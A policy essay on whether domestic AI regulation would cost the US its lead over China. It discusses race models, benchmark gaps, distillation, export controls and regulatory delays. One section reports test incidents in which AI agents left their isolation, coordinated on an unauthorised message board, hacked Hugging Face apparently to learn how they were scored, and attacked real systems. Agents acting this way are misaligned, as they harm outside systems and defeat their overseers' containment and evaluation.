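Some economists conclude that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, but that conclusion follows from how they define security. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Alignment work slows the growth of capability, so a country that does more of it loses security if its rival keeps racing. Both countries therefore cut alignment to the minimum. This measure leaves out the harm from an AI disaster, which is the reason for restraint, so racing is necessarily the better choice in the model.

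*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is harder to dismiss because it includes the possibility of global ruin and still concludes that racing is the only rational strategy. It attributes this to a "cancellation effect". If a catastrophe would hit both countries whoever caused it, and the rival is going to deploy the dangerous system anyway, a country faces the same ruin whether or not it holds back. Its choice then depends only on the prize for winning. Even a country that fully accounts for the harm to itself ignores the equal harm to its rival, so it deploys earlier than is best for the world.

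In the break-even formula, the cancellation effect means that a unilateral rule barely reduces the risk of disaster. That may be true if two countries are about to deploy equally dangerous systems at the same time. It is less plausible if one country is well ahead, or if each additional careless developer adds to the risk.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach the opposite conclusion under some conditions. In their model, two states choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Catastrophe is possible only if the winner has been racing, in which case its probability is 15%, a figure based on surveys of experts. Racing against a state that pauses improves the odds of winning. The best choice depends on how bad a catastrophe would be, how much the winner gains, how far ahead the leader is, and how uncertain everyone is about what it takes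 to build superintelligence.

Their formulas give the points at which each state should change strategy. In one case they map, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low. If the two states are also evenly matched, each should race whatever the other does when a catastrophe would be less than 2.6 times as bad as losing. Between 2.6 and about 10 times, they are in an assurance game, where each should pause if the other does. Above that, each should pause whatever the other does.

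If one state has a lead big enough to give it an 88% chance of winning when both behave alike, pausing alone lowers that chance to 62% but also lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to less than 6%. Pausing is worthwhile for the leader if a catastrophe would be at least 2.4 times as bad as losing. The state behind has less to lose from taking risks, so it keeps racing unless a catastrophe would be about 4.6 times as bad as losing. Between those two values, the leader does best to pause even though its rival is racing. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

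The model weakens the argument that the United States must not regulate because it is ahead and wants to stay there, since a comfortable lead makes unilateral restraint less dangerous. Restraint is dangerous when rivals are nearly level, so Sacks's version of the argument, that a short lead makes every month count, fits the model better.

In the model, though, a state that pauses can still win the race and never causes a catastrophe, which sounds more like slow and perfectly careful development than a pause. This makes pausing look better than it would be in practice. Two of the seven co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence. The paper suggests that a moratorium may be closer than people think because states increasingly see AI as dangerous. Its evidence includes Biden's executive order, which Trump has since rescinded.

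### What changes if each side can check?

Governments make decisions about AI repeatedly, which can make cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that both countries restrain their developers until one catches the other cheating, and then race for ever. Economists call this threat a "grim trigger". Suppose also that cheating takes k periods to discover.

A country that keeps the deal gets 3 in every period. A cheater gets 4 for k periods and then 1 for ever. How these compare depends on the discount factor, δ, which is how much a country values the next period relative to this one. At δ = 0.9, a benefit one period away is worth 90% of the same benefit now. Keeping the deal is at least as good as cheating when:

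3 ≥ 4(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏ

This simplifies to δᵏ ≥ 1/3. Cooperation survives as long as each side discovers cheating within ten periods at δ = 0.9, or within four at δ = 0.8. So checks need not be instant, but they must be faster when governments are less patient.

The discount factor also covers the chance that the game ends. If there is a 10% chance in each period that one side gains a permanent advantage, δ cannot be above 0.9, even for a perfectly patient government. And the threat does not deter a cheater who can win outright before anyone notices. Breakout time matters because the calculation holds only if the honest side can still race after it discovers the cheating.

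*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) builds a richer version for AI with two firms, and suggests the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, at a speed between 0 and 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, less than 1. Whenever the best model is ahead of safety research, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

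Fudenberg and Koh ask when the firms will "pace", meaning develop only as fast as safety research allows, without any government making them do it. In the simplest case, the risk of disaster per unit of time is a constant, λ, while the best model is ahead of safety. The answer then depends on two cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), lasting restraint is impossible, because either firm would gain by racing.
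- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and so is racing. Each firm's best choice depends on what it expects from the other.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable but an endless race is not, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one-half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The risk is equivalent to 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs, so both outcomes are stable. A leader that slows down while its rival races on ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. Slowing down alone is therefore a small mistake in this example, and both firms would be better off if they paced together.

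They then suppose that each firm can hide a new model for some time before deploying it. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if this lag is short enough. With a constant risk and the growth and discount rates from the same example, the longest lag that sustains pacing is about 0.09 units of time at a risk of 0.6, and about 0.61 units at a risk of 0.9. Greater danger makes cheating less attractive because the cheater would also suffer the disaster it makes more likely. Rivals can therefore tolerate slower inspections when they think a technology is very dangerous than when they think it is moderately dangerous, but they have to agree on the danger.

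Openness has the opposite effect in the best-known model of AI races, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins without a disaster. The "enmity" e is therefore the harm of losing as a share of the harm of disaster.

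If nobody knows how capable any of the n teams is, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε gains about ε × se/µ from a better chance of winning, where e is the enmity between teams. It loses about ε/n from the added risk of disaster if it was going to win anyway. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en). If that number is 1 or more, teams choose full safety. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, it is zero, so making defeat less frightening can improve safety as much as any treaty. But if two teams with full enmity each learn their own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, and it stays at 67% if they also learn each other's.

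The two results concern different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong they are before making a single choice, and those in a weak or close position take more risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms can see and respond to what their rival is doing. Two governments would therefore do well to prove to each other that they are keeping to their limits, but might be wise to reveal as little as possible about how close the race is. Doing both is hard, because an inspector who can confirm a limit on training will probably learn something about the AI model.

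*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that verification slows the race during development but creates instability near the end, when a party could break out and win.

### How can both sides end up waiting?

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Although both were willing to slow down if their competitors did, nobody slowed down.

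If two countries each adopt a policy of "we will if you will", both may restrain themselves or neither may. The outcome can depend entirely on how they start. When each country copies what the other did last time, they will keep restraining themselves indefinitely if both began that way. If both began by racing, they will keep racing, and each can truthfully say that it is only responding to the other.

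In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study how two firms might end a race when stopping is permanent and each would want to stop if the other did. If they see each other's decisions immediately, they always stop by a definite point, because the first to stop knows the other will notice and follow. If they learn of each other's decisions slowly, the race can go on forever, because a firm that stops falls behind for a long time before its rival reacts. In one of their examples, this happens when a firm takes more than 15 units of time on average to detect that its rival has stopped.

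Faster detection rules out the endless race in that example, but each firm now prefers to stop second, because it gains a small advantage by racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. When detection is quick, this advantage is so small that the standoff is short.

Distrust makes things much worse. If each firm thinks the other might never stop under any circumstances, and trust is low enough, the firms always race to ruin. A modest improvement in monitoring could even hurt, by ruling out a deal to stop simultaneously without making either firm willing to stop first. In an example with a very dangerous technology, each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop at only about 8%. If news about the rival takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, the firms can still agree to stop at the same moment. If it takes between roughly 0.6 and 2.3 units, that agreement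 collapses, because a firm loses little by racing on until the news comes. Below about 0.6 units, a firm does better by stopping first.

People do seem to respond to their rivals in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development, in a simplified version of the kind of race Han and other colleagues modelled in 2020. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Among 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high when the opponent had just made one.

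The paper's title overstates its evidence. The data did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players took as many risks when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The findings about rivals come from later, exploratory analysis. The effect of falling behind was only just statistically significant in one version of that analysis and not significant in another. It applied to players who had just chosen safely, while among those who had just made an unsafe choice, being ahead was associated with slightly more risk-taking. The setback harmed only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

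One side can break the deadlock by offering terms that take effect only if the other side accepts them. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, suppose the United States offers China a deal that both can check. If China accepts, both countries get 3, and if it refuses, both race and get 1, as they would have without the offer. Fear of falling behind is a good reason for a country not to restrain itself alone, but it is not a reason to withhold such an offer.

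Governments may have other reasons to stay silent. An offer can reveal how worried a country is and so weaken its bargaining position. China might also drag out the talks while its companies catch up, but the delay would help them only if the United States restrained its own developers in the meantime, which a conditional offer does not require.

### What do the models leave out?

Most of these models have two players and treat each as a single decision-maker. The United States has several companies at the frontier, and their closest competitors are often one another. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams usually means more danger. An American law that binds OpenAI, Google and Anthropic equally would stop them from undercutting each other on safety, whatever China does. A model with one player per country leaves out this benefit.

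Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real countries are not single actors. The United States holds a presidential election every four years, and a president who wants to win the next one may not do what is best for the country over twenty years. This short-term focus would lower the discount factor and shorten the time that inspectors have to catch cheating. Elections also affect trust, because China has to consider whether the next president will honour the agreement. Companies that would lose money under a deal can lobby against it, and the models above don't account for lobbying.

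The main models also don't account for the follower learning from the leader. Armstrong and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues, and Fudenberg and Koh all treat a rival's speed as independent of how far ahead the leader is. If Chinese companies depend partly on distilling American models, an American slowdown would slow them too, and a unilateral rule would reduce the lead by less than the models imply. But some models also make assumptions that favor restraint. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety research advances at a steady rate and that everyone knows how far it has progressed, while real governments would have to argue about whether it had caught up.

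Perhaps the most important omission is that the two states may disagree about the danger. Roussel and colleagues give both the same estimate of how bad a catastrophe would be, and suggest studying different beliefs in later work. If American leaders thought superintelligence could kill everyone and Chinese leaders thought it was mostly hype, the United States might be in an assurance game while China was in a prisoner's dilemma. Reassuring China would then achieve nothing, because China would race anyway. The United States would have to change Chinese leaders' minds about the risk, or make cheating easy to detect and penalize it. China could also be the more worried of the two, with an American president who calls the danger a hoax.

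## How large is the American lead, and what would losing it cost?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to ten months behind the best American ones. Researchers get these figures by giving many models the same standard tests, called benchmarks, and finding when an American model first scored about as well as the best Chinese model does now.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. It reports that every model at the top of the scale since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Individual scores are uncertain, though. Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scores 145, with a confidence interval from 140 to 153. That range runs from below the score of an American model from February 2025 to above the score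 of one from December 2025.

The American government makes its own estimates through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models (CAISI, 2026). CAISI gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, choosing the scores that best fit all the test results. The further a model's ability exceeds a task's difficulty, the more likely the model is to solve it. DeepSeek's model came out about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high for OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 as for DeepSeek's model.

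### Why the estimates differ

DeepSeek's own tests suggested a gap of only two months. Some of CAISI's results show where the difference comes from:

| Test | Public questions? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
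| PortBench (programming) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (reasoning) | No | 79% | 63% | 46% |

DeepSeek's model nearly matches the American ones on the public tests and falls far behind on the other two. Developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, and may tune a model for the tests customers look at. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look bad. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. Models with published weights, the best of which are Chinese, were eight to ten months behind on private tests but only four to six months behind on public ones.

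Revising a test can also change the measured gap while the models stay the same. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, three points behind the leader. A later version of the index gives more weight to private questions and to long tasks that a model carries out by itself. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts Kimi's score on the newer version at 46 or 47, 11 or 12 points behind the top closed models.

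American companies then released stronger models. By 8 December, the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, and the top ten were all American, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) from the Chinese technology site Huxiu. The article compares this with a four-point gap in January. The comparison probably exaggerates the change, because the January scores seem to come from the easier version of the index.

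Percentages are even harder to interpret, because a 3% gap can mean very little or several months of work, depending on how close the models are to a perfect score. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap between Chinese and American models fell to 6% in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% in October.

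The gap also varies by skill, and in hacking it narrowed quickly. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, against 28.5 for the best American models. Five months later, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's tightly restricted Claude Mythos 5 on new simulated networks, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). K3.1 Pro completed one of the attacks in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts are too few to rank them, and two OpenAI models had already succeeded on a harder network where both failed. The institute says the best open-weight models have consistently trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months.

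All these comparisons depend on which models testers can use. CAISI's eight-month estimate is based on publicly released models, so it leaves out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners that same April. If the strongest American models are unreleased, the true lead is longer, though Chinese companies may be holding models back too.

The American lead in general ability can reasonably be estimated at about eight months, give or take several months, and the American releases of the autumn have probably lengthened it. Sacks's estimate of six to nine months is therefore plausible.

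### How rivals catch up

A follower can move faster than the leader did because it already knows what works. Researchers publish their methods, companies release weights that anyone can study, and staff take what they know to their next employer. Even American companies struggle to keep a lead over each other. No model had completed the 32-step attack before Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that within about a month OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos.

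Distillation is more controversial. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, accuses Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Claude Fable, according to The Decoder. Moonshot said K3's gains came from its own changes to the model's architecture.

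American companies then strengthened their defences against distillation, and Chinese developers released no major model for about two months. Many people took the gap as proof that these developers had depended on copying. The gap ended in October, when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) offers as a counterexample in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. The model is good evidence that Chinese companies can do more than copy. But it does not show how much copying helped, because Moonshot might have collected American models' answers earlier or found a way past the new defences.

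Some Chinese companies also get around limits on chips. Anthropic's paper mentions that American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

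Even if the United States stopped one Chinese company from catching up, others might still do so. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes a changing group of dozens of capable Chinese developers, compared with three leading American ones.

Regulation would change how fast the leading country moves, so it matters how its rivals are catching up. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that we should ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own chips, talent and data, and a part obtained from the United States through smuggling, distillation, espionage and returning staff.

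Suppose the American lead is eight months and American companies stop for six. If Chinese companies keep up their present speed, the lead falls to two months. If half of that speed comes from the United States and the government cuts off that half, the lead falls only to five months. Without the cut-off, Chinese companies could keep copying the best American model through distillation until they matched it, and would have to rely on their own work only after that. A government that wants to slow its developers safely therefore has a strong reason to stop distillation first.

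### What could make the lead last?

America's lead in compute is much larger than its lead in models. Anthropic cites an analysis that found Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huxiu reports an estimate that OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, at least 36 times as much as DeepSeek. If compute were all that mattered, a 36-fold advantage should have produced a lead much longer than eight months, so either Chinese companies use their chips far more efficiently or they get a lot of help from American work.

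American companies also have more capital and revenue to spend on chips. More chips let their researchers run more experiments, which helps them find better methods. AI could strengthen this effect by doing more of the research itself. According to Huxiu, the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude has risen from under 1% to 26%. If AI speeds up progress, a lead of the same length also becomes more valuable, because at double the speed, eight months contain what used to be 16 months of progress.

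Export controls are meant to preserve the advantage in chips, and Anthropic calls them "incredibly successful". China began spending heavily on its chip industry years before the controls, yet still cannot make enough advanced chips. Chinese executives say that the shortage holds them back, and one described the effect of supplying American chips as "huge, really huge". The executives may be exaggerating because they want to buy more chips, but Chinese officials who call the controls futile also have an interest in seeing them lifted. It is fairly safe to say that the controls have limited Chinese compute. It is much harder to estimate how many months they have added to the American lead, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without them.

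American policy has also been inconsistent. Rendall and colleagues note that the government has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

The government tightened the controls again in November 2026. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the controls, the crackdown on distillation and other pressures could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. EconoTimes reported that limits on advanced computing might delay the Chinese model GLM-5.5 from November into 2027. But these are forecasts, and companies can keep using the chips they already have. The effect on released models may not be clear until well into 2027.

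Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, warns in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, that controls could speed up China's efforts to build its own advanced chips and supply chains, which later controls could not restrict. Anthropic had already argued that there is little evidence of Chinese chipmakers catching up. Both could be right, since Anthropic is concerned with the next two years and Ding with the next ten or more.

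### Would losing be a disaster?

Anthropic's paper describes two versions of 2028, when the company expects AI to be powerful enough to transform economies and armies. In the better one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing, so democracies have time to set rules for the technology. In the worse one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster. The current American lead is close to the one in the worse scenario, so Anthropic is asking for a much longer lead than the United States has.

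Anthropic's case that losing the lead would be grave starts with repression. Dictators have always needed people to watch and arrest other people, and AI could do much of that work. Anthropic also argues that an army could deploy a new AI capability in "weeks, not years". If a Chinese company had built Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have had first access to a system that finds and exploits software flaws by itself.

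Another argument concerns safety. Anthropic says that only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of last year. In a CAISI test it cites, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting past safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

None of this is an argument against regulating American companies. Anthropic proposes tightening chip controls, stopping distillation, and exporting American AI. It warns that in a close race governments may avoid sensible rules "for fear of falling behind", and it wants a longer lead partly for that reason.

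Other people believe that the winner would gain permanent control. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this the "dominance doctrine" and set out its steps:

1. AI systems take over AI research. Progress then depends on how good a country's AI already is, so even a small lead keeps growing.
2. The leader uses its AI to develop weapons and defences that its rivals cannot match, perhaps including a missile shield that makes their nuclear weapons useless.
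3. By threats or by force, the leader shuts down every other advanced AI programme, which makes its position permanent.

Aschenbrenner thinks "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if the first step happens quickly. If he is right, even a short delay could do enormous harm, and the falling-behind argument would outweigh the case for almost any rule that slowed developers at the wrong moment.

Each step could fail. Spies could steal the leader's methods, research could stall for lack of chips, or rivals might protect their nuclear deterrents, as Fearon expects. But the doctrine does not have to be likely to matter. If each step had an even chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole chain would be one in eight, which is far too high to ignore when the result is permanent domination. The same reasoning applies to losing control of AI, so a small chance of an enormous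 loss is an argument for both sides and cannot settle the dispute.

Some forecasts of a runaway lead now look wrong. In a pitch to investors quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". So far, rivals at home and abroad have caught up with particular models within months. That could still change if AI takes over much more of the research.

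Ding disputes the assumption that being first matters so much. He studied the history of more than ten general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and found that they took decades to change economies and armies. Electricity changed armies mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than through dramatic new weapons. A country gains power when its firms and institutions learn to use a technology widely, and Ding thinks China is bad at this. It has strong cloud computing companies, for instance, but its businesses use the cloud at half the American rate. On this view, China could match American models and still be well behind in using them.

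The best objection is that AI may spread faster than electricity did, especially if it can adapt itself to each user. Ding grants that AI could be different, but describes a small experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers had AI write all of a product's code. For a time, they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop". Larger organisations would presumably have more problems to fix.

Who is right depends on what the AI is used for. A few people with a model and a computer can attack a weakly defended network without first reforming an army. AISI put the cost of each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro at about $42. Defenders can move quickly too. According to Anthropic, the developers of the Firefox web browser fixed more security bugs in one month with Mythos Preview's help than in all of 2025. In hacking, then, a short lead gives defenders a few valuable months to repair software before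 everyone has the same tools. Ding's history is a better guide to overall economic and military strength, where a delay of a month or two should hardly matter.

If Ding is right, a safety test that delays the most advanced model by two months would do the United States little harm. The falling-behind argument would apply more to rules that made hospitals, factories or the army slow to adopt ordinary AI, which could do much more harm.

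### What harm can AI do without a rival?

Some of the danger comes from a country's own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

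Anthropic disclosed four more break-ins between July and September. It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they attacked real systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

China played no part in these incidents, and no Chinese promise would have prevented them, but an American rule on how companies must contain such tests might have. The break-ins happened at the companies with the best models, so being ahead did not protect anyone from them. A supporter of the falling-behind argument can fairly reply that the damage was tiny compared with losing a war, although decisive advantage is still a forecast and the break-ins have already happened.

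Trying to stay ahead could make such failures more likely. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a race leaves less time for alignment research, diverts people and money from it, and encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. In their October 2026 paper with Matthew Rendall, they developed the argument and named three dangers in a race to superintelligence: the United States could lose it, it could lead to war, or people could lose control of the winning system.

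Rendall and colleagues note that past arms races also carried the dangers of defeat and war, and that only the loss of control is new. But a race in AI could lead to war in new ways. Governments cannot count AI as easily as missiles, so two countries could each believe that they would win a fight. A country that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Taiwan, which China claims, makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, giving the two countries another reason to clash. Rendall and colleagues do not treat such a war as likely, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and attacking a nuclear power's data centres would be extremely dangerous. Still, the danger is a problem for those who believe AI will bring a decisive advantage, because the more convincing their case is, the stronger China's motive to stop the United States by force.

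People who favour staying ahead have two good replies. If China will race whatever the United States does, American restraint may only change who wins. And a longer lead should make companies safer if a close race makes them careless, as Anthropic argues. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing at all, and if they are right, the first reply fails. The second reply assumes that American companies cut corners because of China. But OpenAI took about a month to come close to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while Chinese companies are around eight months behind. Anthropic and OpenAI would still be racing each other even if the United States extended its lead over China to two years.

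## How much would regulation slow American developers?

The second premise of the falling-behind argument is that domestic rules shrink America's lead. The frontier AI laws that American states have passed barely do so, while a long pause clearly would. Most other proposals fall in between, and their effect depends more on how long they make a developer wait than on how much they cost.

The effect of a delay also depends on what the developer has to delay. A company that has to hold back a finished model for a month loses a month of sales, but its researchers can spend that month on the next model. If the company has to stop training, it loses research time. Stopping training directly helps China catch up, while lost sales do so only if they eventually leave American companies with fewer chips.

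### Disclosure and incident reporting

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover nearly the same developers and reserve their heavier duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). These large developers must publish a framework describing their risk thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluations and cybersecurity. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. New York also charges them fees to fund a new enforcement office, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

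A researcher at AEI, a free-market think tank, asked leading language models to read the RAISE Act and estimate the work it would create. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or roughly one full-time employee. These are rough estimates for an early version of the law, and the researcher thinks that official projections of such costs are often too low. But even if the true figure were ten times the highest estimate and each hour cost $500, the total would be about $14 million. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, which is more than $14 million every two hours.

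The extra work is probably smaller still. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the law would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Neither law requires a delay, because a developer can publish its report on the day it releases a model. A company could still lose a few days if its lawyers were slow to finish the paperwork.

Opponents worry more about having to comply with fifty different state laws than about any single law. So far, the main frontier AI laws have become more alike. New York amended the RAISE Act to adopt California's revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* suggests this could make it easier to comply in several states. Where the two laws still differ, a developer can usually follow the stricter one. For example, a report filed within 72 hours also meets a 15-day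 deadline. This would not work if one state required something that another prohibited.

### Testing before release

CAISI, the government's testing centre, has voluntary agreements with major developers to check their models before release for dangers involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government 30 days to review some frontier models before release. The order did not require licensing or pre-clearance (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

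Trump refused to sign an earlier version in May, saying he did not want anything to "get in the way of that lead", PBS reported. Although he makes the falling-behind argument, he was later willing to ask companies to allow a month for review. Some in the industry had expected the review to take longer.

Thirty days is about an eighth of an eight-month lead, but the actual loss should be smaller because developers already test their models before release, and the government can conduct its review at the same time. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for up to 30 days in their release schedules. Companies that do so might lose no time, but others might release their models a month late.

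A law that required much longer tests could delay American releases by months. *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, an article in Transformer by the act's author, describes a hypothetical company that spends six months on safety testing and loses customers to a competitor that spends three. The first company then cuts its testing to three months, then two, then one. A legal minimum of six months would stop American companies from undercutting each other in this way, but each American release could come up to five months later than it would with one month of testing, and Chinese releases would not be delayed.

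### Licensing

The United States has no licensing law for AI, but events in June 2026 came close to testing one. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a possible way around their safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and customers began to regain access on 1 July, after 19 days without the models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

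The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* treats this as the start of licensing in America and complains that the government seemed to improvise the rules. A proper licensing law could be less disruptive because it would apply before customers came to depend on a model, but it could also take much longer. If the regulator had 30 days and its silence counted as approval, licensing would take about as long as the review in Trump's order. Without a deadline, it could take indefinitely long. The Economist worries that regulators could hold back several generations of models and then allow a sudden jump in ability.

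The Commerce Department's order could also have slowed research. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that as much as 70% of technical staff at leading American AI companies were born abroad, so a rule barring foreign nationals from using a model can lock out many of the engineers meant to improve it.

They also argue that the order damaged trust in American AI. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that no government could cut off. A frontier model takes much longer than a day to build, so the order can have affected only the timing of the release and the advertising. But some foreign customers may now choose Chinese models.

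A month without any revenue would have cost Anthropic $5.6 billion at the third quarter's rate. Waiting for a licence would cost much less, because its older models would stay on sale. The company has $131 billion on hand to cover the loss.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). It also warns that stricter Western rules could let competitors in less regulated regions develop and grow faster (Zhou, *The China Clause*, 2026). These warnings are weak evidence for the falling-behind argument, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus to avoid being sued later for hiding one.

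### Liability

Under liability rules, a developer doesn't have to file anything or wait for approval, but it must pay if its model causes harm. The United States has no federal liability statute for AI, so courts are working out the rules case by case. In one of the cases that Graylin and Rosenwasser mention, Florida is suing OpenAI over an allegedly defective product. The European Union (EU) has given its members until 9 December 2026 to treat AI systems as products, which can make developers liable even if they were not careless.

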